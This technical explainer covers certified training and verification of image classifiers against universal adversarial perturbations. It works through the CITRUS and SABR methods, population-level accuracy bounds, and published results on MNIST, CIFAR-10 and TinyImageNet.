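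The attacker in this calculation may use a different δ for each group, while a universal attacker has to use the same δ everywhere. Xu and Singh's Theorem 3 shows that the average is still a valid lower limit for the universal attacker. Suppose the test set has M images, split into groups of equal size. Let w be the largest number of errors that a single δ can cause on the whole test set, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the largest numbers that a single δ can cause in each group. The theorem is

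1 − (w₁ + w₂ + …)/M ≤ 1 − w/M

To prove the theorem, take the δ that causes w errors on the whole test set and count its errors in each group. The counts add up to w. The count in the first group cannot exceed w₁, because w₁ is the most errors that any δ can cause there, and the same is true of every other group. So w is at most the sum w₁ + w₂ + … over all groups. A sound verifier never underestimates any of these terms, so w is also at most the sum of the certified figures.

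The result depends on how the inputs are grouped. Suppose the sign classifier from the first section has four inputs, two at +0.5 and two at −0.5, and ε = 1. One δ can fool both positive inputs or both negative inputs, but never one of each, so the worst-case accuracy on all four is 1/2. If the inputs are split into two groups with one positive and one negative input each, the average worst-case accuracy over the groups is also 1/2. If the positive inputs form one group and the negative inputs the other, the attacker can use a different δ for each group and fool every input, so the average is 0. Both averages are valid lower limits, but a limit of 0 is useless because accuracy can't be negative anyway.

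When each group has one image, the attacker picks a new δ for every image, and the average is the ordinary per-input certified accuracy. Groups of five therefore measure robustness to an attacker weaker than a per-input attacker but stronger than a universal one.

### How much small groups lose

Larger groups restrict the attacker more, so the expected worst-case accuracy can only rise or stay the same as the groups grow. Take six random images and leave out each one in turn, which gives six overlapping groups of five. Suppose the worst δ for the six images causes w errors. Each misclassified image appears in five of the smaller groups, so this δ causes 5w errors out of 30 classifications across them. This is an error rate of w/6, the same as on the full group of six. An attacker who can choose a different δ for each smaller group causes at least as many errors, so the average error rate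 in groups of five is at least as high as in the group of six. The same argument works for any group size, while Mummadi and colleagues considered only doubling.

The loss can be large. Suppose the sign classifier receives inputs at +0.5 and −0.5 with equal probability, so that its true worst-case accuracy under a universal perturbation is 50%. In a random group, the attacker fools whichever kind of input is more common. An exact verifier would then report these averages:

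| Group size | Expected worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 31.3% |
| 20 | 41.2% |
| 100 | 46.0% |
| 1,000 | 48.7% |

Testing on groups of five understates this classifier's accuracy by almost 19 percentage points, even though every group was verified exactly. The gap could be smaller or larger on a real network, and CITRUS's published scores don't show its size because they all come from groups of five.

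Results from an incomplete verifier need not follow this pattern. RACoon can treat a group of five more thoroughly than a large group because five images have only 31 non-empty subsets, so certified accuracy could fall as groups grow. Tighter verification of groups is still rare. Fukuda and colleagues call branch and bound "much underexplored" for problems that involve several runs of a network.

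### From a sample to the population

Everything so far concerns images the verifier has processed. For new images, the relevant quantity is U(δ), the share of the whole population that the network classifies correctly under a given perturbation δ. If δ* is the perturbation in the box that minimizes U, then U(δ*) is the network's true accuracy under the worst universal perturbation.

Zeng and colleagues prove a lower limit on this number in their Theorem 2. Draw n images at random and certify them as one group, with the result ĉ. With probability at least 1 − ξ,

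U(δ) ≥ ĉ − t for every δ in the box

where the slack t solves

(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ)

The probability refers to the draw of the images. At ξ = 0.1, at least 90% of possible samples would give a true limit.

The difficulty is that the box contains infinitely many perturbations, and the δ that does most damage to the sample depends on the sample. Statisticians usually handle this by showing that the sample is representative for every δ at once, which costs much more slack. Zeng and colleagues need the sample to be representative only at δ*. The network and the population determine δ*, and the sample has no influence on it. Their proof has three steps:

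1. The certified accuracy ĉ is the lowest certified share that any δ leaves on the sample, so it is at most the share that δ* leaves.
2. The share that δ* leaves on the sample is an average of n independent zeros and ones. Bennett's inequality, a standard result about such averages, shows that it exceeds the corresponding share of the population by more than t with probability at most ξ.
3. The share of the population that is certifiably correct under δ* is at most the share that is actually correct, which is U(δ*).

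Together, these steps give ĉ ≤ U(δ*) + t. The equation for t comes from the second step, with the variance of each zero or one set to its maximum, 1/4. The equation does not include the number of pixels or the size of the network.

Zeng and colleagues also state a sharper version of the limit, which adds the gap between actual and certified accuracy at δ*. Nobody can compute that gap without knowing δ*, but the simpler limit leaves it out and is therefore pessimistic whenever the linear bounds are loose.

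The table gives t at 90% confidence for group sizes that researchers have used. The last column uses Hoeffding's inequality instead of Bennett's in the second step, which makes the slack √(ln(1/ξ)/(2n)). Zeng and colleagues' paper doesn't include this substitution, but it is valid for the same averages and always gives a slightly smaller slack.

| Images in one group | Used for | t | Slack with Hoeffding |
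|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | CITRUS | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 10 | RACoon on CIFAR-10 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 20 | RACoon on MNIST | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 50 | RABBit | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 100 | Zeng and colleagues, main tests | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | Zeng and colleagues, population example | 0.035 | 0.034 |

We can therefore infer very little about new images from a single group of five. Even if the verifier certified all five, Theorem 2 would guarantee only 38% accuracy on the population.

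With 1,000 images the limit becomes useful. For a four-layer MNIST network with no robust training, Zeng and colleagues report a population limit of 84.73% at ε = 6/255, with at least 90% confidence. Adding back the slack of about 3.5 points implies that the program certified about 88.2% of the sample. Their main tests used only 100 images at a time, and there the same network averaged 78.67% certified accuracy over three runs at the same ε. Subtracting the slack for 100 images would leave a population limit of about 67%.

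The larger sample raised the limit by about 17.5 points, and the smaller slack accounts for only eight of them. The rest comes from the higher certified share, as expected if it is harder for a single δ to fool 1,000 images than 100. Chance may account for part of this, but the standard deviation between the three runs was only 3.68 points.

### Averaging many small groups

CITRUS's score is an average over 2,000 groups of five images, which makes it far more reliable than a score from one group. Xu and Singh prove their limit only for the test set, so the extension below to the population is not theirs.

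Suppose the test images are independent draws from the population and the groups were formed without looking at the images. The 2,000 group results are then independent numbers between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, with n now counting groups, their average exceeds its expected value by more than

√(ln 10 / (2 × 2,000)) ≈ 0.024

with probability at most 10%. The expected value is itself no higher than U(δ*), because the worst δ for a group does at least as much damage there as δ* does. Subtracting 2.4 percentage points from the published average therefore gives a population limit at 90% confidence. For CITRUS on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where the published figure is 39.88%, the limit is about 37.5%.

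If the attacker must use one δ for every image, a different argument gives a smaller margin. The average over groups is at most the network's accuracy on all 10,000 test images under δ*, by the reasoning behind Theorem 3. That accuracy is an average of 10,000 independent zeros and ones, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln 10 / 20,000) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 points, and the lower limit for CITRUS becomes about 38.8%.

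The 37.5% limit holds even if the attacker sees each new group of five images before choosing a δ for that group. It applies to expected accuracy, so accuracy on any particular group may be lower. The 38.8% limit holds only if the attacker fixes δ without seeing the new images, which is the usual meaning of a universal perturbation.

The second argument also closes a small gap in how later work uses Theorem 2. Banerjee and Singh, and later Suresh and colleagues, cite the theorem as the link between their groups of images and the population. But Zeng and colleagues' proof needs each image's bound to depend on that image alone, and the joint tuning in RACoon and RABBit breaks this condition. The second argument avoids the problem because it uses the network's actual accuracy under δ*, which doesn't depend on the bounds, and only requires the verifier to be sound.

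With groups of five, the certified figure is therefore valid but lower than it could be. Certifying more groups reduces the statistical slack, but only larger groups can reduce the loss from letting δ change between groups. Larger groups are feasible, since RACoon has handled groups of 25 CIFAR-10 images, although on smaller networks than most of those trained with CITRUS.

### Which new images the limit covers

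Theorem 3 concerns only the test set, so it needs no assumption about where the images come from. Both methods of generalizing to the population assume that the certified images are drawn independently from one distribution and that future images come from the same distribution. If the distribution of inputs changes after deployment, the limit no longer applies.

Even for a standard dataset, it can be hard to say which distribution the images come from. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) treats the 10,000 MNIST test images as a sample from the distribution of handwritten digits, and notes in a footnote that, for the sample to be unbiased, the distribution should be the handwriting of American employees and high school students. A population limit computed on MNIST therefore applies to digits written by those people, and it may not hold for a bank that reads cheques from another country.

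The network must also be fixed before the images are drawn. If developers train on the certified images, or use them to choose settings such as the size of the small boxes in CITRUS, δ* depends on the sample and the second step of the proof fails. Comparing several finished networks on one test set is a smaller problem, because dividing ξ by the number of networks corrects for it. For ten networks, the slack on 10,000 images rises from 1.1 to 1.5 points, and all ten limits hold simultaneously with 90% confidence.

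A population limit also doesn't identify which images are safe. Under the MNIST limit of 84.73%, up to 15.27% of new digits could be misclassified under the worst δ. A user who needs assurance about a particular digit has to run a per-input verifier on it.

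## How does certified training against a shared perturbation work?

CITRUS attacks every image in a small batch, adds each perturbation to all the other images, and draws a small box around each result. It then trains the network to lower an interval bound propagation (IBP) bound on the loss over those boxes. It leaves out an image's own perturbation because a universal attacker can't fit the perturbation to one image. The small boxes come from SABR, an older method for per-input perturbations. Two theorems about perturbations that fool several inputs determine where the boxes go.

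### SABR and its small boxes

The IBP bound gets looser as the box of allowed perturbations grows. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certified Training* that training on tighter bounds has tended to give lower certified accuracy, because the loss becomes harder to optimise. Their method, SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), keeps the loose IBP bound but shrinks the box.

SABR first picks a radius τ smaller than ε. (This τ is unrelated to the constant τ in Zeng and colleagues' program.) An eight-step PGD attack then searches the full box for the perturbation with the highest loss on an image x. SABR clips every entry of that perturbation to the range from −(ε − τ) to ε − τ. The result, v, is the centre of a small box of radius τ that always lies inside the full one. The loss is

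L_SABR(x, y) = L_IBP(x + v, y, τ)

where the right-hand side is the IBP loss over all inputs within τ of x + v. At τ = 0 the box is a single point and SABR is adversarial training. At τ = ε the small box is the full box and SABR is ordinary IBP training.

L_SABR is an upper bound on the worst loss in the full box if PGD finds the true worst perturbation, because the small box then contains it. PGD doesn't guarantee this, so L_SABR can be too low. Müller and colleagues measured this error on an MNIST network small enough for an exact solver. On 100 test images, L_SABR often missed the true worst-case loss, but it was generally closer than either the IBP bound or the loss found by a stronger PGD attack.

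Shrinking the box reduces the IBP error more than proportionally. In trained networks most ReLUs have negative inputs, and a ReLU whose input interval lies entirely below zero outputs exactly zero, so its output interval has no width. A narrow interval around a negative midpoint is more likely to stay below zero than a wide one. Suppose that three quarters of the midpoints are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and the rest evenly between 0 and 1. A formula that Müller and colleagues derive for such cases gives an average output half-width of 0.25r + 0.125r² for input intervals of half-width r. This is 0.375 at r = 1 and about 0.026 at r = 0.1, so making the input interval ten times narrower makes the output about 14 times narrower on average, and this extra reduction multiplies from layer to layer.

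The position of the box matters as much as its size. Müller and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 with τ at only 5% of ε, and certified the first 1,000 test images against per-input perturbations:

| Centre of the small box | Clean accuracy | Per-input certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack (SABR) | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Weaker one-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Random point | 84.1% | 28.3% |
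| The unperturbed image | 82.5% | 27.4% |

CITRUS centres each image's boxes on attacks against other images. If those attacks were unrelated to the image, the boxes would probably work about as badly as random ones.

Networks trained on small boxes also need a better verifier. When Müller and colleagues trained with τ = ε, IBP certified almost as many images as MN-BaB, a much more precise branch-and-bound verifier. As they lowered τ, the share IBP certified fell quickly, while the share MN-BaB certified rose before it fell. The networks had become more accurate, but certifying them required tighter bounds than those used in training. They were still far easier to verify than adversarially trained networks. At ε = 2/255, IBP could not determine the sign of the input for 3.7% of the ReLUs in the SABR network, compared with 1.2% for IBP training and 65.5% for adversarial training.

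SABR helps much less at larger ε. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised clean accuracy from 66.84% to 79.24% and per-input certified accuracy from 52.85% to 62.84%, compared with IBP training. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 48.94% to 52.38%, but certified accuracy hardly changed. Verification with MN-BaB gave 35.30% for the published IBP network and 35.25% for a SABR network. Müller and colleagues also used a relatively larger "small" box at 8/255, with τ = 0.7ε instead of the 0.1ε used at 2/255, so it covered 70% of each pixel's allowed perturbation range.

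Recent papers still use small boxes. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) tried boxes with a tenth of the attack radius on networks that compress and reconstruct images, and notes that the training bound is unsound. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) uses the SABR loss to train networks that should stay robust after compression.

### Perturbations that fool several inputs

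SABR still trains each image against its own worst perturbation. To target universal perturbations, Xu and Singh count how many inputs the network misclassifies under the same perturbation. They call δ a k-common perturbation if the network misclassifies at least k inputs in the data when δ is added to them. This count includes inputs that the network also misclassifies without δ.

Let C(k) be the set of all k-common perturbations in the box. A perturbation that fools three inputs also fools two, so C(3) lies inside C(2), which lies inside C(1). Define a risk for each k:

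R(k) = E [ max over δ in C(k) of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

As in per-input risk, every input gets its own worst δ, but only from perturbations that fool at least k inputs. Now let u be the perturbation in the box with the highest average loss, and let K be the number of inputs it fools. Theorem 1 is the chain

universal risk ≤ R(K) ≤ R(K − 1) ≤ … ≤ R(2) ≤ R(1)

The first inequality holds because u belongs to C(K), so the loss it causes on any input is at most the highest loss that any perturbation in C(K) causes on that input. Averaging over the inputs preserves the inequality. The other inequalities hold because lowering k enlarges the set, and a maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. R(1) is at most the per-input risk because C(1) is part of the full box.

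The sign classifier shows how much the chain can reduce the excess over the universal risk. Take three inputs at +0.5 and one at −0.5, with ε = 1, and let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Any δ ≤ −0.5 fools the three positive inputs, and any δ ≥ 0.5 fools only the negative one, so the universal risk is 3/4 and K = 3. C(1) contains the perturbations from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, so R(1) is 1, the same as the per-input risk. C(2) and C(3) contain only those from −1 to −0.5, which never fool the negative input, so R(2) and R(3) are both 3/4 and k = 2 is enough to remove all the excess.

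### Choosing k = 2

A larger k gives a tighter bound, but if k exceeds K, u is no longer in C(k) and the bound can fail. Computing K requires either u or the exact set of harmful perturbations for every input, and neither is feasible to compute. Xu and Singh therefore choose k = 2, the smallest value that requires a perturbation to harm more than one input.

They defend this choice by arguing that if u fools only one input, training has probably already succeeded. That is plausible but not certain, because with uncapped cross-entropy u could be a perturbation that makes one image extremely wrong, while a different perturbation fools many. The condition K ≥ 2 is easy to meet on a whole training set anyway, but CITRUS applies the bound to batches of five, where the condition is much harder to meet.

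C(2) is still too expensive to compute, even for one batch, because it requires intersecting the harmful regions of different images. Theorem 2 replaces the intersections with something simpler. Let S(j) be the set of perturbations in the box that fool image j. For image i of the batch,

max over δ in C(2) of L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ≤ max over δ in any S(j) with j ≠ i of L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

where C(2) now refers to the batch. The reason is short. Any δ that fools two images of the batch fools at least one image other than i, so it belongs to some S(j) on the right-hand side. The right-hand side therefore takes its maximum over a set that contains all of C(2). S(i), the set of perturbations that fool image i, doesn't appear, and this is what separates CITRUS from per-input training.

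The larger set also contains perturbations that fool only image j. They usually add little to the bound, because the network still classifies image i correctly under them.

Xu and Singh's proof of Theorem 2 is longer than necessary and assumes that a perturbation that fools the network on an image never gives a lower loss than one that doesn't. Cross-entropy can violate this assumption when there are three or more classes. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each, it classifies the image correctly with a loss of 0.92. If it gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, it misclassifies the image with a loss of only 0.80. The theorem still holds because the containment of the sets is enough to prove it.

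### The CITRUS loss and algorithm

The sets S(j) are also unknown, so Xu and Singh stand in for each one with a SABR box. The loss for image i is

L_CITRUS(xᵢ, yᵢ) = Σ over j ≠ i of L_IBP(xᵢ + vⱼ, yᵢ, τ)

where vⱼ is the result of attacking image j. For each batch, training goes as follows:

1. Attack each image j with 20 steps of PGD, keeping every pixel change within ε − τ, to get vⱼ.
2. Add vⱼ to every other image i in the batch.
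3. Use IBP to bound the loss of image i over the box of radius τ around xᵢ + vⱼ.
4. Add up these losses for all pairs with i ≠ j and update the weights to reduce the sum.

For a batch of five images, CITRUS needs five attacks and 20 boxes, four for each image. SABR also needs five attacks but only five boxes, so CITRUS takes several times as long to train.

Theorem 2 uses a maximum, but the loss uses a sum. The sum can safely replace the maximum because cross-entropy is never negative, so the sum is at least as large as its largest term. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Xu and Singh found that the average sum over the four boxes was close to the average maximum, which suggests that one box usually accounts for most of an image's loss.

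Treating the four inputs from the sign classifier example as one batch shows how the loss differs from SABR's. The attack on each positive input is v = −0.8, and the attack on the negative input is v = 0.8. With τ = 0.2, the boxes around these attacks run from −1 to −0.6 and from 0.6 to 1. When an input is perturbed with the attack on an input of the same sign, the lowest margin in the box is −0.5 and the loss is 0.974. With the attack on an input of the opposite sign, the lowest margin is 1.1 and the loss is 0.287.

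| Input | SABR loss | CITRUS loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each positive input | 0.974 | 2 × 0.974 + 0.287 ≈ 2.24 |
| Negative input | 0.974 | 3 × 0.287 ≈ 0.86 |

SABR penalises all four inputs equally. CITRUS mostly penalises the three positive inputs, which a single perturbation can fool together. It puts little penalty on the negative input, which no perturbation can fool together with any other input.

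### Which parts are proved

Both theorems are correct, but the number that CITRUS minimises is not an upper bound on the universal risk. The gap begins with the batch. Theorem 1 needs u to fool at least two inputs, and in a batch the two must be among the five images. A perturbation that fools 10% of all inputs fools two or more of five random ones with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.081

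So in about 92% of batches, the k = 2 bound isn't guaranteed to cover this perturbation, even though the perturbation may be the worst one for the whole dataset.

The gap is less serious than it sounds because training reshuffles the images. If the perturbation fools a particular image, CITRUS can penalise it there whenever it also fools at least one of the other four images in the batch. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so over many epochs most such images will share a batch with another fooled image many times. The table gives both probabilities for three batch sizes, and also for a perturbation that fools 37% of inputs. That is the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the finished CITRUS network for 8/255 misclassifies without any perturbation.

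| Batch size | Two or more fooled (10%) | A fooled image has company (10%) | Two or more fooled (37%) | A fooled image has company (37%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 14% | 37% |
| 5 | 8% | 34% | 61% | 84% |
| 10 | 26% | 61% | 93% | 98% |

The condition is therefore easiest to meet when networks perform poorly. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it almost never holds for the finished network. The certified universal accuracy of 98.41% means that no universal perturbation fools more than 1.59% of the test images, and a perturbation that fools 1.59% would fool two images in only about 0.2% of groups of five. The theorems can therefore explain little about why CITRUS works there, at least in the later stages of training.

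The attacks are approximate too. S(j) may be large or have several separate parts, but CITRUS represents it by the single point that PGD finds. The algorithm also doesn't check whether the attack succeeded. If no perturbation fools image j, S(j) is empty and Theorem 2 imposes no requirement for it, but CITRUS still places a box at vⱼ and trains the other images on it. This makes the network more robust than the theorem requires, possibly reducing clean accuracy.

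The boxes cover only a tiny part of the region's volume. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, counting three colours, so a box with τ = 0.7ε covers 70% of the range of each value but only 0.7³⁰⁷² of the volume, or roughly 10⁻⁴⁷⁶. Adding boxes can't fix this, because the number needed to cover the region grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, as Müller and colleagues observe. The problem is less severe than the volume suggests, because the loss is similar at nearby points and training on one box also lowers the loss around it. But the training loss doesn't limit how high the loss can be in the rest of the region.

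IBP errs in the opposite direction. The CITRUS loss can therefore be too high because IBP is loose, or too low because the boxes miss the worst perturbation. It is impossible to tell from the loss value alone which error is larger.

This is acceptable because the certificate doesn't depend on the training loss, so a bad loss can't produce a false certificate. After training, the relational verifier bounds the margins over the full box of radius ε, not just near an attack. If training on the small boxes missed a weakness, the verifier fails to certify the affected images, which lowers the certified accuracy.

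### What the ablations found

Xu and Singh varied three parts of the method on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Their standard settings were a batch of five and the τ/ε ratio of 0.7 from SABR.

The most informative test adds each image's own attack back to the loss:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Certified universal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| CITRUS with the image's own attack | 50.24% | 40.06% |

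Adding an image's own box to the loss lowers clean accuracy by almost 13 points and raises certified accuracy by 0.18 points, or 18 images in 10,000, which is too little to distinguish from chance. In the last epoch, the average loss from an image's own box was much larger than the sum of the average losses from the other four, so training mostly works to reduce that box's loss. This helps explain the drop in clean accuracy.

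Most of CITRUS's gain in clean accuracy over SABR must come from leaving out the image's own attack. Müller and colleagues trained SABR on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and a shorter attack, and these differences in settings could also have produced the gain. But when this test included the image's own attack and kept the small batches, the results were close to SABR's 52.38% clean and 41.57% certified universal accuracy.

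The certified figures may also understate the robustness of CITRUS. The two networks in the table differ by 13 points in accuracy on clean images but have almost the same certified accuracy. Milder training usually makes a network harder to verify, as it did with SABR, so CITRUS may be robust on some of the images it classifies correctly even though the verifier can't prove it. Checking both networks with a more precise verifier could settle this.

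Xu and Singh varied τ/ε from 0.3 to 0.9. Larger boxes tended to lower clean accuracy and raise certified universal accuracy. This is the usual trade-off, since a larger box covers more harmful perturbations and makes the IBP bound looser. Box size also affects how much CITRUS differs from ordinary IBP training. Every centre vⱼ lies within ε − τ of zero, so when τ is more than half of ε, every box contains all perturbations up to 2τ − ε, including those that fool only the image being trained on. At the standard ratio of 0.7 with ε = 8/255, CITRUS therefore trains every image against all perturbations up to 0.4ε, or 3.2/255. Whose attack the box surrounds matters only for larger perturbations. At a ratio of 0.9, this limit rises to 6.4/255, and CITRUS is close to ordinary IBP training.

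This limits how much CITRUS can gain from the shared perturbation at large ε. SABR needed large boxes at 8/255. If larger perturbations need a ratio at least as high, CITRUS and per-input training will still differ only in a narrow part of the region. At 2/255, with a ratio of 0.1, the boxes need not overlap at all.

Xu and Singh tried batch sizes from 2 to 10. Certified universal accuracy was low at 2, rose quickly and then levelled off, while clean accuracy tended to fall. The levelling off may reflect the chance that a perturbation that fools one image also fools at least one other in the batch. For a perturbation that fools 37% of inputs, this chance is 37% in a batch of two and 84% in a batch of five, so larger batches can't add much. If this is the reason, more accurate networks would need larger batches, because their worst perturbations fool fewer images. Each image needs a box for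 every other image in the batch, so the training time per image grows in proportion.

### Larger k and other regions

Xu and Singh mention two ways to improve the bound that they did not try. One is to raise k above 2. They note that tighter bounds may be usable but that their effect on training time and accuracy is unknown.

The argument behind Theorem 2 extends directly to k = 3, because any δ that fools three images of a batch fools at least two images other than image i. CITRUS would therefore need to attack pairs of images, searching for one perturbation that fools both. A batch of five has ten pairs, and each image would receive boxes from the six pairs that don't include it, for a total of 30 boxes compared with 20 for k = 2. The extra computation is modest, but batch size is a bigger obstacle. A perturbation that fools 10% of inputs fools three or more of five only 0.9% of the time,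 so k = 3 would probably also need larger batches, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size.

Mummadi and colleagues had already used such attacks in shared adversarial training. They split each batch into groups and computed one PGD perturbation per group, which took essentially the same amount of computation as attacking every image separately. Their training gave no certificate, but using small boxes around the group perturbations would combine this method with certified training. A perturbation computed for a pair may still cause only one of the two images to be misclassified, in which case it is not a 2-common perturbation.

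The other option is to give the region a better shape. Xu and Singh acknowledge that a box around one attack may not be the most precise approximation of the harmful set. A box lets each pixel vary independently, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the directions that harm many images at once lie mostly in a much smaller subspace. A region stretched along those directions might cover more of the shared perturbations while being narrower in other directions. IBP could handle this region with a small change, by using intervals for the subspace coordinates and merging the map from those coordinates to pixels with the network's first layer.

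Results from SABR suggest that precision alone won't be enough. When Müller and colleagues kept the small boxes at 2/255 but replaced IBP with CROWN-IBP, which generally gives tighter bounds, per-input certified accuracy fell from 61.0% to 56.7% and clean accuracy stayed about the same. Letting the box extend beyond the allowed region, so that it matched the attacker's options less closely, raised certified accuracy slightly, to 61.9%. A region that matches them more closely would have to keep the loss as easy to optimise as plain boxes do.

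## How do accuracy and certification change with perturbation size?

On CIFAR-10, both clean accuracy and certified universal accuracy fall steeply as ε grows from 2/255 to 8/255. CITRUS has higher clean accuracy than competing methods at both sizes, but at 8/255 it no longer has the highest certified universal accuracy. Both accuracies fall mainly because larger perturbations make the computed bounds looser, and tightening them again during training requires giving up useful features.

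### The published results for CITRUS

Xu and Singh compared CITRUS with three certified training methods for per-input perturbations: IBP, SABR and TAPS. TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and a PGD attack to the rest. They tested the methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes. On MNIST, ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 equal 25.5 and 76.5 grey levels. The last column shows certified universal accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

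| Dataset | ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified universal accuracy | Certified / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | IBP | 98.84% | 98.12% | 99.3% |
| | | SABR | 99.23% | 98.37% | 99.1% |
| | | TAPS | 99.19% | 98.65% | 99.5% |
| | | CITRUS | 99.27% | 98.41% | 99.1% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | IBP | 97.67% | 94.76% | 97.0% |
| | | SABR | 98.75% | 95.37% | 96.6% |
| | | TAPS | 98.53% | 95.24% | 96.7% |
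| | | CITRUS | 99.04% | 95.61% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% | 59.41% | 88.9% |
| | | SABR | 79.24% | 65.38% | 82.5% |
| | | TAPS | 79.76% | 66.62% | 83.5% |
| | | CITRUS | 83.45% | 66.98% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% | 39.05% | 79.8% |
| | | SABR | 52.38% | 41.57% | 79.4% |
| | | TAPS | 52.82% | 40.90% | 77.4% |
| | | CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% | 63.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | IBP | 25.92% | 18.50% | 71.4% |
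| | | SABR | 28.85% | 21.53% | 74.6% |
| | | TAPS | 28.98% | 24.71% | 85.3% |
| | | CITRUS | 35.62% | 26.27% | 73.8% |

CITRUS has the highest clean accuracy in all five settings and the highest certified accuracy in three. The methods hardly differ on MNIST, where tripling ε lowers CITRUS's clean accuracy by 0.2 points and its certified accuracy by 2.8 points.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CITRUS has 3.7 points more clean accuracy and 0.4 points more certified accuracy than TAPS, the best rival. The difference in certified accuracy is 36 images in 10,000, which is within the sampling error of about half a point, so the two methods are effectively tied on certification. At 8/255, CITRUS has 10.3 points more clean accuracy but 1.7 points less certified accuracy than SABR.

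From the smaller perturbation size to the larger, CITRUS loses 20.3 points of clean accuracy, compared with 26.9 for both SABR and TAPS. It loses 27.1 points of certified accuracy, compared with 23.8 for SABR and 25.7 for TAPS. Its ratio of certified to clean accuracy therefore drops from 80% to 63%, while SABR's drops by three points. Some of CITRUS's drop may reflect robustness that the verifier can't prove. Accuracy under a strong universal attack would help show how much, but Xu and Singh's tables don't include it.

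These results cover at most two perturbation sizes per dataset, so they don't show where between 2/255 and 8/255 CITRUS falls behind on certification, or what happens above 8/255. The first universal attacks on ImageNet used 10/255. The two CIFAR-10 settings also differ in the ratio of τ, the radius of the small boxes, to ε. With SABR's ratios, τ grows from 0.2 to 5.6 grey levels, a factor of 28, while ε grows by a factor of four.

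### Networks without certified training

Zeng and colleagues tested more perturbation sizes, on networks with standard or adversarial training. The table compares their shared-perturbation proofs with per-input proofs. Each figure is the average of three runs of 100 images. ResNet-2B is a small residual network, in which shortcut connections carry values past some layers.

| Network | Training | ε | Per-input proof | Shared proof | Gain in points |
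|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Conv-small | standard | 4/255 | 94.00% | 95.00% | 1.0 |
| | | 6/255 | 80.67% | 86.33% | 5.7 |
| | | 8/255 | 52.33% | 63.33% | 11.0 |
| MNIST Conv-small | adversarial at 32/255 | 16/255 | 94.67% | 95.33% | 0.7 |
| | | 32/255 | 34.67% | 44.33% | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-2B | adversarial at 8/255 | 1/255 | 43.33% | 46.33% | 3.0 |
| | | 3/255 | 28.67% | 33.00% | 4.3 |

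The gain from treating the perturbation as shared grows with ε in all three networks. Much of this growth occurs because the shared proof can only add images that the per-input proof has missed, and there are more of these at larger ε. On the standard Conv-small network, the per-input proof misses 6% of the images at 4/255 and 48% at 8/255. As a fraction of the missed images, the gain doesn't rise steadily: it is 17% at 4/255, 29% at 6/255 and 23% at 8/255.

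The gain also has to disappear once the perturbation is large enough, because the linear bounds become so loose that some δ leaves every image uncertified and the mixed-integer program returns zero. On Conv-big, the largest of the MNIST networks, the gain fell from 3.7 points at 4/255 to 2.0 at 6/255, and at 8/255 neither method certified anything. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives only trivial results for very large perturbations, and note that per-input verifiers have the same limitation.

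For networks with certified training, the evidence is mixed on whether the gain from certifying against universal rather than per-input perturbations grows with perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, Xu and Singh's universal figures for SABR exceed Müller and colleagues' per-input figures by 2.5 points at 2/255 and 6.4 points at 8/255. For IBP, the gap shrinks from 6.6 points to 3.8. The two sets of figures come from different verifiers, so neither trend is reliable.

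Certified training clearly extends the range of ε over which networks can be certified. Standard training left Conv-small with 63% certified accuracy at 8 grey levels, while every method in Xu and Singh's comparison kept about 95% on MNIST at 76.5. The networks and verifiers differ here too, but those differences are unlikely to account for most of a ninefold difference in perturbation size.

### Undecided ReLUs

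A ReLU is undecided, or unstable, if its input can be either negative or positive within the allowed perturbations. Suppose a neuron in the first layer has weights w and receives the input z when the image is unperturbed. A perturbation can move that input by at most

r = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The ReLU is undecided whenever |z| is smaller than r, and r grows in proportion to ε.

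Only undecided ReLUs introduce error into a linear bound. If a verifier encloses one between two parallel lines, the vertical gap between them is

(r² − z²) / (2r)

For a neuron with z = −0.3 and r = 0.2, the input stays between −0.5 and −0.1, so the output is always zero and there is no gap. If ε grows fourfold, r becomes 0.8, the input can range from −1.1 to 0.5, and the gap is 0.34.

The average gap grows just as steeply. If the values of z are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the share of undecided ReLUs is r and the average gap is r²/3, for r up to 1. Quadrupling ε then quadruples the number of undecided ReLUs and makes the average gap 16 times as large. Later layers receive ranges that are already too wide and add errors of their own. This helps explain why doubling ε lowered Conv-small from 95% to 63%, although some of the lost images may be truly vulnerable.

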